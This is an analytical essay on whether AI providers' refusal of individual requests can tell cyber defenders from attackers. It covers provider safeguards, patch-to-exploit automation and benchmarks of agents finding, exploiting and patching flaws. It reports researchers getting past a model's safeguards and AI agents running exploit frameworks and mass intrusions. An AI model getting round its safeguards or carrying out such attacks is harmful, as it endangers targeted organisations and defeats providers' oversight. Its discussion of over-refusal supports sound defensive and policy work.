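# Can refusing individual requests separate cyber defenders from attackers?

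## What request-level refusal is and what it would have to separate

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to keep those models from helping people break into computers. Much of this effort consists of refusing requests. The company's system judges each request, and the user gets either an answer or a refusal. A request-level policy is a rule for making this judgement from a single request and its answer alone.

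Such rules are hard to write for computer security because most of it is useful for both defence and attack, or "dual use". Defenders look for flaws in software, show that the flaws are real, repair them and test the repair. Attackers also look for flaws and need to know that they are real. The problem became widely known in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities.

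### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose an online shop keeps each invoice on its own web page, at an address that ends in the invoice number. A customer changes the last digit, and the server sends back a stranger's invoice. The programmers made the server check that the visitor had logged in but forgot to make it check whose invoice it was.

This sort of mistake is common and can do serious harm. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, issued jointly by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and an Australian counterpart, lists a 2019 incident that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files from one US organisation, including bank statements and mortgage payment documents.

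The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not want. A spelling mistake on the invoice is also a bug, but it is not a vulnerability because nobody can use it this way. CERT/CC, a long-established US centre that coordinates the reporting of vulnerabilities, gives a slightly wider definition in *Vulnerability*. It covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

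A proof of concept is an input or short program that shows a vulnerability is real, without being a finished attack. For the shop, it could be a single request, sent from one test account, for a second test account's invoice. If the invoice arrives, the flaw is there. *On Definition of Vulnerability Discovery*, written by Huopio and Pasanen at the Finnish Defence Research Agency, adds that a proof of concept should include some way to confirm that it triggered the flaw, such as a particular error message, and that it generally has no other effect on the system.

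An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain something. Here it would be a program that collects other customers' invoices in bulk. The shop is a convenient example because this exploit does little more than repeat the proof of concept, but it is misleading because getting from demonstrating a flaw to profiting from it can take a great deal of work. Huopio and Pasanen point out that an exploit against a modern operating system commonly has to chain several vulnerabilities together and evade security controls.

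A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability. The shop's programmers add the missing check, so that the server sends an invoice only to the customer it belongs to. CISA recommends such a check on every request that reads, changes or deletes sensitive data. The programmers then rerun the proof of concept. If the server now refuses the first account's request, the patch works. Finding a vulnerability, fixing it and checking that the fix works is called the find–fix–verify loop.

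*Vulnerability and penetration testing*, guidance for people who build UK government digital services, distinguishes two ways to find out how well a whole system withstands attack. A vulnerability assessment looks for potential weaknesses. A penetration test attacks the system to find weaknesses and learn how easy they are to exploit. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The tester has authorisation, which is permission from the system's owner to test or attack it. Someone trying to steal the shop's invoices does not have this permission, but may send identical traffic to its server.

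### Where a system can stop a request

Developers can train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and it then writes the refusal like any other reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes such training. It includes simulated agent work, in which the model runs commands and uses tools, so that it learns to act safely as well as answer safely. OpenAI also trained the model to follow a second, stricter boundary, under which it declines most of the dual-use security work it would normally help with. The company applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it considers higher risk.

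Separate AI systems called classifiers can also label requests or answers and block them. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller than the main model. They run during the conversation and block the response when a user asks for a potentially harmful security task or the model starts to produce harmful output. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier sorts messages by topic and sends any it flags as related to security, biology or chemistry to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer with a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity instead of its text. When one of these is triggered, the answer pauses partway through while another check determines whether the content is harmful.

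Or the system can pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes this approach as of Fable 5.2. When a classifier flags a request for offensive techniques, such as building exploits or malware, the system re-runs it on Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, and tells the user. The reasoning is that the danger lies in what the strongest model can do and the others can't, so that is what to withhold. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Customers who use the models through the API, the interface for other people's software, get the switch only if they set it up.

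The line is in a different place for each model. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also pass some requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives exploit generation, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities as examples of what can trigger the switch. Requests to scan source code for vulnerabilities stay with the stronger model, which matters a lot to the shop's programmers because they have the source code. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, a similar switch is optional. A user whose request is waiting on an extra safety check can retry it with a faster, less capable model.

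Providers also search past traffic for misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists this offline detection alongside trained refusals and classifiers. A provider that finds misuse this way can close the abuser's account, but it cannot take back an answer the abuser already has.

### What a decision can rest on

Each of these mechanisms has to base its decision on some information. A user might ask for a short program that logs in to an online shop as one customer and requests another customer's invoice.

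A strict request-level policy considers only the words of the request and the program the model would write in reply. The wider conversation may also show that the user pasted in the shop's source code ten minutes earlier and asked where the access checks were. In real products, the boundary between request and conversation is blurry. Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. A strict request-level policy is therefore somewhat idealised, but it is useful for establishing the least information a provider could have.

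Workflow-level judgement is based on a sequence of requests and actions, in one session or across several. It would distinguish a user who runs the program against a copy of the shop on a private machine, changes the server code and runs it again from one who points it at the live site and saves what comes back. OpenAI's account of the threats it plans for gives a reason to look this widely, which is that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. This is not always technically possible. OpenAI's monitor for catching agents that exceed their instructions cannot link certain API requests into a full sequence, because those requests carry no lasting conversation identifier.

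Some safeguards also use an account's history. After a run of security requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily apply extra checks to every request from the account, including those unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes thresholds of suspicious traffic above which the company can temporarily suspend API access. The suspension applies to one end user if the customer's software labels its users individually, and to the whole organisation if it does not. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests, presumably because it has less history to use. Anthropic says it is factoring account trust signals into its safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5.

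The last basis is verified access, under which a provider checks who a user is and what the work is for, then loosens the restrictions. OpenAI announced such a scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sorts approved users into three tiers. Anthropic's treatment of exploit development and penetration testing illustrates the case for verification. It classes both as high-risk dual use and writes, "What separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context", meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. At Fable 5's relaunch, Anthropic expected to block such work until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

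Verifying a user's identity still doesn't show that they are authorised to test a given system. A provider can confirm that a user works for a reputable testing firm without knowing whether the shop being tested hired that firm. OpenAI tells approved customers that their access does not set the scope of an engagement, and that they should check each sensitive action against that scope themselves.

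Some useful clues require no knowledge of the user. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, an article by a security company that advises on refusal policies, suggests weighing technical difficulty, because undergraduate material, unlike expert material, is easy to find elsewhere. It also suggests weighing timing. A request to exploit a flaw published yesterday, which most system owners have yet to patch, deserves more suspicion than the same request about a flaw several years old.

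### Two ways to be wrong

A false refusal is a legitimate request that the system refuses or blocks. A missed misuse is a harmful request that it answers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, the day after Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model. This was a clear false positive, though it came from the biology filters and not the security ones. In security, a false refusal can itself cause harm, because the invoices may stay exposed for longer if the shop's programmers cannot get help confirming the flaw.

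Irregular assumes that any policy will sometimes refuse defenders and sometimes help attackers. A policy could avoid the first error by answering every request, or the second by refusing every request, so separating defenders from attackers has to mean keeping both errors low at once.

Suppose a provider refuses a fraction *p* of all requests at random. It then refuses a fraction *p* of the legitimate requests and answers a fraction 1 − *p* of the harmful ones, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever *p* is. A rule separates the two groups at all only if its error rates add up to less than 1. This is a weak standard, because a rule that refuses 1% of legitimate requests and misses 60% of harmful ones meets it with a sum of 0.61 but still answers most harmful requests.

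Making a system stricter is therefore different from making it more discerning. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Widening the margin lets through fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Better separation would reduce one of these errors without increasing the other. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports this kind of gain for GPT-6 Astra, which handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. Those tests covered OpenAI's safety policies broadly, so they do not establish how well the model distinguishes one security request from another.

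There are also options between refusing a request and simply answering it. Irregular describes several, including answering while monitoring the user and answering only after some verification. Switching to a weaker model is another. A defender who gets an adequate answer from Opus 4.8 loses less than one who gets nothing, and an attacker gains less than Fable could have provided. These options reduce the harm from each error, but they don't settle which users should get which treatment.

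### Three questions in one

If a defender and an attacker ask for the same program in the same words, a rule based only on the request must either help both or refuse both, so it will either assist the attacker or block the defender. How much this matters depends on how often it happens, which depends on the answers to three questions.

The first question is whether the two kinds of work share steps. If defenders could find, fix and verify without doing what an exploit writer does, a provider could refuse the attacker's steps with very little effect on defenders. The shop example suggests some overlap, at least in the proof of concept, but one simple web flaw is weak evidence about operating systems or browsers.

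Defenders and attackers who take the same steps might still write different requests, so the second question is whether a single request shows the difference. A defender may supply source code, name a test environment or ask for a patch in the same message. An attacker may have no reason to do any of this, or may do all of it to pass as a defender.

The third question is whether information beyond a single request can separate defenders from attackers when the request alone cannot. The conversation, the workflow, the account's history and the user's verified identity each provide some evidence. But this evidence takes effort to collect, and a patient attacker may be able to fake it, avoid leaving it, or use a stolen account or identity.

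## Security practice: how defenders' repair work compares with exploit development

Defenders and attackers begin with the same work, then diverge. To refuse only the attackers' work, a provider needs to know where they diverge and whether some defenders also need the later stages of exploit development.

### The stages side by side

OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* describes the defender's work for maintainers of software whose code anyone can read. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, and they agree on when to make it public. The maintainers assess the report, write and test a patch in private, then release the patch and announce the flaw at the same time.

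An attacker who has reproduced a flaw usually still has to make the exploit reliable, combine it with others if it is not enough alone, deliver it to a target and stay hidden while acting there. Technology Magazine's (2026) summary of an attack run with Anthropic's Claude lists discovering and validating vulnerabilities first, then stealing credentials and moving through the victim's network.

| Work | Defender | Attacker | Comparison |
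|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searches the code or receives a report | Searches the code or hears of a flaw | Shared |
| Reproducing it | Triggers it on a test machine | Triggers it on a test machine | Shared |
| Judging what it allows | Rates its severity | Decides whether to pursue it and combines it with other flaws | Similar |
| Repeated testing | Checks that the patched software withstands the original input and variations on it | Makes the exploit work reliably on different machines | Similar |
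| Repair | Writes the patch, deploys it and discloses the flaw | Nothing | Defender only |
| Attack | Nothing, except in a penetration test | Delivers the exploit, hides and acts on the target | Attacker only, except in a penetration test |

Rating a flaw's severity can involve much of the reasoning that goes into an attack. When a report is unclear, OpenSSF suggests asking the reporter what an attacker could ultimately do if the code stayed as it is. The answer may depend on other flaws. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, discusses a flaw nicknamed wp2shell that a less persistent researcher could have filed as a way around a permission check. Further investigation showed that it could be combined with other weaknesses to let an outsider run code on the server. An attacker would have had to do the same investigation. Maintainers sometimes need to know the steps of an attack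 too, because OpenSSF advises them to release a partial patch that breaks the chain of steps if they cannot finish a complete one in time.

Testing a patch only loosely resembles making an exploit reliable. Both can involve running many variations of one input, but the defender wants every variation to fail against patched software on machines the defender controls, while the attacker wants one to succeed on somebody else's machine, which may have a different software version or settings.

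Defenders also have to do work that an attacker can ignore. OpenSSF asks maintainers to avoid patches that remove features or force users to change their own software, because many users will then delay the update. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders as a whole cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

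### Why defenders reproduce a flaw before fixing it

Many vulnerability reports are mistaken or exaggerated. *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report by InternetUA on AI models that refuse security work, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, who argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a bug is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The supposed vulnerability may be practically unreachable, depend on a rare configuration, or not allow the action the developers fear. A controlled attack settles these points and shows how urgent the repair is.

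CERT/CC's *Report Validation* treats a vulnerability report as an assertion that somebody has to check, and advises software makers to give their analysts virtual machines, a test network and debugging tools to do so. A proof of concept or a list of steps that reproduce the flaw counts in a report's favour, while failing to explain what an attacker would gain counts against it. CERT/CC does not accept raw output from a fuzzer (a program that feeds software malformed input to see what breaks) as a vulnerability report. OpenSSF advises maintainers not to issue a security advisory if they can neither reproduce a flaw nor reach the person who reported it.

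This puts a burden on the finder as well as the maintainer. In its instructions for reporters, CERT/CC asks for proof-of-concept code or reproduction steps, and warns that recipients may delay or reject a report that contains too little information. A researcher who finds a flaw in another company's product may therefore have to write a proof of concept to get it fixed, and may never see the patch. To an AI provider, that researcher's requests would look like an attack, because they would include work on the exploit but none on the repair.

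Anley's argument is about confirming that a flaw is dangerous, but a programmer can sometimes repair a flaw without doing that. Adding a plainly missing check may take a minute, whereas finding out whether anyone could abuse the gap may take days. CERT/CC also does not insist on reproducing every reported flaw. When the conditions are too hard to recreate, analysts can weigh the reporter's reputation against the impact claimed.

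A programmer who patches a flaw without first reproducing it has no way to check the repair. A test that passes both before and after the patch is no evidence that the patch did anything. The test has to fail before the patch, and to make it fail, somebody has to trigger the flaw.

Practice at reproducing flaws also makes people better at finding them. Analysts who confirm reports learn how a product tends to fail. With training and support, they can start to find new flaws themselves, according to CERT/CC's *Technical Analysis*. CERT/CC built some of its own discovery tools this way.

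### A file reader that fails to check a length

A hypothetical program opens documents and displays their titles. Each file begins with the length of its title. The program reserves a fixed amount of memory for the title, then copies in that many characters without checking that they fit. Ordinary documents have short titles, so nobody notices the flaw for years. Then a user opens a damaged file in which the listed length is enormous, and the program writes past the end of the reserved memory and crashes.

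A programmer fixing a crash caused by over-long titles writes a test that opens a file with such a title and passes if the program rejects the file with an error message. The test should fail at first, because the current version crashes instead. An attacker looking for a way in also wants a file that crashes the program. The two files can be identical byte for byte, and someone who had only the file could not tell which of the two people had made it.

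Repair work and exploit development diverge after the crash. The programmer adds the missing length check, reruns the test and sees it pass, then adds a few more tests for lengths close to the limit. The file that caused the crash stays in the project's collection of tests so that nobody reintroduces the flaw by accident. The programmer doesn't need to know whether anyone could have used the flaw to do something worse than crash the program.

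The attacker usually has more work to do, none of which helps anyone write the missing check. So far the file has only crashed a program on the attacker's own computer, which gains the attacker nothing. To take over someone else's computer, the attacker has to make the program do something the attacker chose, despite the protections in modern operating systems. The attack then has to work again on machines the attacker has never seen. A victim must also open the file, and the victim's security software must not catch it.

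How soon the programmer's work diverges from an attacker's depends on the setting. If the program runs on a server and opens every document that customers upload, a crash may take the service down for everyone, so the programmer's test file is already a working attack. If the programmer has two hundred different crashes and time to fix twenty this month, it would help a great deal to know which of them could give an attacker control, and finding out means taking some of the attacker's next steps.

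### What a patch gives away

When the programmer releases the repaired file reader, anyone can compare it with the old one and see that it now checks the length of the title. That change shows where the flaw was and roughly what triggers it. If the programmer publishes the test along with the patch, as open-source projects often do, anyone can download the triggering file.

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could recover such an input from the patch automatically. Given a program *P* and its patched version *P′*, their system had to find an input *x* that breaks a stated safety rule when *P* runs it but not when *P′* does. It succeeded for five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. According to earlier research that they cite, it took about 24 hours for 80% of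 the computers using Windows Update to even check for a new patch.

Brumley and colleagues' definition of an exploit also describes a good test of a patch. The programmer's file is a valid *x* because it breaks the old reader but not the new one. It counts as an exploit because their definition covers any input that breaks the safety rule, whatever an attacker might gain from it. They pointed out that software makers could also use the technique to decide which bugs to fix first.

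The security firm Errata Security objected to this use of the word in its 2008 reply, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*. In its view, the paper had automated only the quickest of the several steps needed to make a working exploit. But people were already doing the whole job by hand, and the firm thought it likely that somebody would have a working exploit for a major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch.

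Some of those people were defenders. The person who wrote the reply had once written detection rules for a product that blocks network attacks. When the finders of a serious Windows flaw refused to publish any details, that person's team worked out the flaw from Microsoft's patch and built a proof of concept, because they needed one to write a detection rule.

AI has since made the job faster and cheaper. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to study Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI used the model to turn these fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim, so they went well beyond the kind of input that Errata Security had declined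 to call an exploit.

Attackers have also automated the process of turning patches into exploits. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google uncovered an AI framework built to do this. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found the framework on an attacker's server, where it monitored popular web applications for security updates, drafted an exploit for whatever each update had fixed, and launched the exploit with no human involved.

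An incident in August 2026 suggests how quickly someone can develop an exploit for a known flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, received a private report of a flaw. Before fixing it, he gave an AI agent the code and a rough idea of where to look. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, recounts that the agent built a working exploit against a local server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly for review, and about ten minutes later somebody was probing his web server for the same kind of flaw. Automated scanners look for this kind of flaw all the time, so the probes may have been unrelated to the fix. The exploit that Madhavapeddy had the agent build as part of his defensive work is better evidence of how quickly exploits can be developed.

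Since the agent had worked from a hint, Madhavapeddy concluded that attackers may not need to see the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this conclusion and a comment by the programmer Simon Willison, who thinks such fast discovery is incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes. An embargo is the period in which the people who know of a flaw keep it private. OpenSSF lists customary limits ranging from 14 days on one mailing list to 90 days at Google.

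A demonstration can also give away information, even without code. In October 2026 a security firm mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to an account that Willison quotes, the video helped other people produce their own proofs of concept faster.

Maintainers can hold back some of this information, but not for long. OpenSSF tells them to test patches in private, because an observant attacker could spot the flaw from a public test before the release. Fewer people then review the patch, so the repair is more likely to be incomplete. OpenSSF expects that keeping exploit details secret after the release will help for a few days at most.

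An AI provider has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it refuses to write exploits but agrees to repair the file reader, the repair still reveals the missing check. Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build exploits from a patch or a public report. It classes the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. Writing a proof of concept and testing a patch fall between exploit generation and repair, and neither appears in Anthropic's published list of permitted and blocked uses.

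### How distinct the attacker's later work is

Repair and exploit development are structurally the same when it comes to finding and reproducing a flaw, and a defender's failing test can be the same file as an attacker's first crash. The Fable 5 dispute arose from this kind of overlap. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who says researchers asked models to fix some code and turned the output into scripts that test the patches. The whole job of exploit development differs from repair because an attacker also has to work on reliability, chaining, delivery and evasion.

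In 2008, Errata Security estimated that gaining control of a program through a known bug was easy about half the time and could otherwise take several days, with further work for each version of the target.

Recent figures also suggest that most flaws are never exploited. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that were found with AI assistance and became public in the first half of 2026. Exploitation was confirmed for 14 of them (1.3%), roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Among flaws that attackers did exploit, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. Attackers exploited about 23% of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure.

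These numbers fit the idea that turning a flaw into an attack takes a lot of further work, but they don't establish it. Attackers may have had no interest in most of the 1,061 flaws, or may have found easier ways in. Some attacks also go unnoticed.

AI is also reducing the effort an attack takes. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes an attack on print-management software at the end of August 2026. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which built a test lab, wrote exploits for two recently disclosed bugs and obtained a list of targets. The first break-in came less than four hours after the operation began, and the security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations. Models can also manage long attacks in simulation. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs,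 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest practice network the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

So the later stages remain different work from repair, but they are no longer reliably slow or expensive. A provider can still refuse to help with delivery or evasion without hindering the programmer who is fixing the file reader, but refusing achieves less if the attacker can take the crash to another model and finish there. The agents in the print-server attack ran on a cheap model with downloadable weights. GLM 5.3, which wrote the Firefox exploits, is also cheap and has downloadable weights.

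### Penetration testing

A penetration tester is a defender who carries out the later stages of an attack. The client often wants to know, for example, whether an intruder could get from a minor fault on the website to the payroll database, and whether anyone would notice. A list of flaws cannot show this, so the tester has to try it.

According to Anthropic, normal parts of a valid security assessment include gaining access by unexpected means, acquiring greater privileges, moving from machine to machine and developing an exploit. It concedes that defenders regularly use some techniques that it prohibits outright, including evading security software and moving data out of a network. It prohibits them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

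In the file-reader example, a tester might turn the crash into a working exploit and send the document to the client's staff to see whether someone opens it and whether the security software raises an alarm. The tester wants the same properties in this file that a criminal would. The exploit has to be reliable, and it may also have to be stealthy, because a test with an easily detected exploit wouldn't show whether the client can catch more skilled attackers.

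A security tester differs from an attacker mainly in authorisation and conduct, rather than technique. Authorisation matters in law but can't be seen in the exploit itself. A careful tester also stays within the agreed systems, takes only the data needed to prove the flaw, and writes a report that the client can use to make repairs. Some of these differences in behaviour appear only at the end of the work, after a provider has had to answer or refuse every earlier request.

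Refusing the later stages therefore affects some defenders much more than others. The programmer who repairs the file reader loses almost nothing, while the tester may lose most of the help that made the model worth using. That help is becoming substantial. The UK defence think tank RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain types of penetration testing. A provider cannot solve this problem for testers by refusing at a different stage, because a thorough test can include every stage of an attack.

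## Agent evaluations: finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

Researchers can measure repair and attack skills directly by testing AI agents on software with known flaws. If every model that repairs well also exploits well, a provider cannot offer one skill without the other and has to tell defenders from attackers among its users instead. If some models are much better at repair than at attack, the provider could also offer one of those.

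### A contest for defenders that paid for proofs

The largest of these tests was the AI Cyber Challenge, run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) covers the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 software projects. The organisers had planted most of the flaws.

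A system earned one or two points for a proof of vulnerability, the contest's name for a proof of concept. A patch earned three to six points because it saves a developer more work. Faster submissions scored higher, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's total. Systems could also earn points for judging whether a scanner's alert was real and for matching patches to proofs. None of these points required an exploit, although DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge had focused on exploitation.

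So a contest built for defenders rewarded them for producing the inputs that exploit writers start from. The organisers needed these inputs to grade the patches. In the 2024 semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw before it could score for patching it, which held back systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's proofs. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that they also checked patches by hand afterwards, so suppressing the crash was not enough.

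DARPA (2024) announced that the semifinal systems had found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. For the final, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws, of which the systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of these, all in Java programs, including three for which they had no proof. Using the competition's database, Zhang and colleagues instead counted 63 planted flaws in the scored projects and 25 real ones, 12 of which were patched.

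The team scores are weak evidence of whether teams that are good at finding flaws are also good at patching them. One team came second on proofs but second to last on patches, mainly because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running.

### Benchmarks for each role

Benchmarks allow cleaner comparisons because they fix the tasks and the scoring method. EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the benchmark covers 120 known flaws and has three modes. In detection mode, the agent writes an audit report, and an AI judge counts how many of the known flaws the report identifies. In exploit mode, the agent attacks a private copy of the Ethereum blockchain, and the scoring software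 checks for effects such as changed balances. In patch mode, the agent must edit the code so that the project's original tests still pass but the tests that carry out the exploit fail.

EVMbench uses working exploits to check repairs. Its developers tested 14 combinations of model and agent software and concluded that agents struggled mainly with finding flaws, rather than repairing or exploiting them.

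*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) had already tested agents as both attackers and defenders and estimated the impact in dollars. It covers only 40 flaws in 25 projects because people had to prepare every task by hand.

Other benchmarks, such as *SEC-bench* (2025), start from flaws already found and fixed. On its 200 flaws, the best agents of mid-2025 wrote a working proof of concept for at most 18% and a successful patch for at most 34%. The patching figure may be too high because the benchmark did not test whether the patched program still worked. According to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, OpenAI reported a year later that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for authorised security work, scored 69.8% on a newer benchmark, SEC-bench Pro.

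*CyberGym* (2025) is larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. An agent receives the source code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best agents managed about 20% in June 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6%. In September 2026, Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its safety document for the model Mythos 5.1 because scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. Defenders and attackers both reproduce known flaws from descriptions, and this step has gone from difficult to routine for agents in little more than a year.

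Two newer benchmarks reuse part of CyberGym's data and start where it stops. One continues to the repair and the other to the attack.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests the find–fix–verify loop on 920 flaws from 139 projects. In the easier setting, the agent receives a proof of concept and a crash log, and only has to write the patch. In the harder setting, it receives only the code and the tools to build it, and has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and patch it without breaking the program's existing tests. Any genuine flaw counts, even if it is not the one the researchers intended.

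*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) also gives the agent an input that triggers a flaw, but asks it to build an exploit. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. To succeed, the agent has to run unauthorized code and use it to retrieve a secret. A second AI then checks that the agent succeeded by using the flaw it was given.

### Whether exploiting and patching improve together

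Three models appear in both studies. The table's first three columns of scores come from Shi and colleagues. The last is calculated from Wang and colleagues' results on 520 ordinary programs, most of which come from the same public collection of crashes as the flaws in CyberGym-E2E.

| Model | Patched a flaw, given a proof of concept | Found a flaw and proved it | Found, proved and patched a flaw | Exploited a flaw, given a proof of concept |
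|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 1.9% |

The three models rank in the same order for patching and exploitation, which is some evidence that the two skills rise together. But GPT-5.4's patching rate was only three percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's, while it exploited about three times as many flaws. Three models are also too few to establish a trend, and the two studies used different time limits and slightly different sets of flaws.

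Older models fit the pattern less well. In an earlier round of 615 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex proved the most flaws (30.2%) but was the worst of the group at patching (58.5%). Opus 4.5 was the best at patching (82.3%) and proved fewer flaws (24.9%). Some of this was due to price, because each attempt had a $10 budget and Opus 4.5 used it up in more than half of its attempts. Without the limit, its success rate on the whole loop rose from 19.2% to 34.1%.

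Results from Anthropic's models are better evidence that models can be similarly good at finding flaws but differ in how well they exploit them. The company's internal test starts from roughly 830 places where a program accepts outside input. The model has to find a flaw in up-to-date software and develop it as far as it can, and it earns the top score by taking control of what the program does next. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found something almost equally often, in 79.4% and 80.0% of trials, but Opus 5 earned the top score 4 times and Mythos 5 earned it 13 times. In a separate test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 built working exploits in 52.4% of trials, against 88.4% for Mythos 5.

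SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic says this gap is deliberate because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. Opus 5 is also the cheaper and generally less capable model, so the training choice may explain only part of the gap. If it does explain part, a provider can make a model less useful to attackers without judging any requests, while losing little of its usefulness to people who only need to find flaws.

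High scores for offence do not guarantee good repairs either. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that required fixing vulnerabilities while keeping the software working. The model produced working code in 59.8% of tasks but secure code in only 19.0%, which put it in the middle of the company's ranking. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that those figures rose to 72.6% and 29% when the same model ran with different agent software. Changing the surrounding software alone raised the share of secure code by ten percentage points, so a single score is limited evidence of a model's ability.

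### Whether a working reproduction improves the patch

In the results from Shi and colleagues, the three models in the table patched 83–87% of flaws when they had a proof of concept, and completed 38–66% of tasks when they did not. The proof of concept may not explain the whole difference, because agents without one also did not know where the flaw was, in projects that typically had more than 600,000 lines of code.

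Most failures in the harder setting came before the agent had anything to patch. After writing its own working proof of concept, GPT-5.4 successfully patched the flaw about 97% of the time, and the other two models did so between 92% and 96% of the time. These rates probably overstate the models' patching ability, since the flaws that an agent can find and trigger unaided are likely to be easier to understand. Isolating the value of the proof of concept would require telling agents where a flaw is and withholding only the triggering input, which Shi and colleagues did not do.

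The AI Cyber Challenge offers some indirect evidence that reproducing a flaw helps with patching it mainly when the reproduction shows where to look. Every finalist's patching system failed to fix the same seven planted flaws in Java programs, as did two agents that Zhang and colleagues tested separately. Four of these flaws made the program loop forever. The patching systems relied heavily on the record that a crash normally leaves of where the program was when it failed, and an endless loop leaves much less information.

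Three finalists tried to patch some flaws they could not reproduce. They treated these patches as risky, limiting how many they submitted or holding them back until late in the contest. Patching a flaw without reproducing it was sometimes feasible. One program contained the same mistake in five places, and some systems that had triggered it in one place recognised the pattern and fixed the rest.

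A reproduction also helps check the patch, but one is often not enough. Zhang and colleagues gave two 2025 agents the correct proof of concept for each flaw. They kept a patch only if the patched program built, withstood the original input and passed its functional tests. Experts then read the patches that had passed these automatic checks and found that 20 of 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent were wrong. Some only hid the symptom, while others blocked one path to the flaw and left another open.

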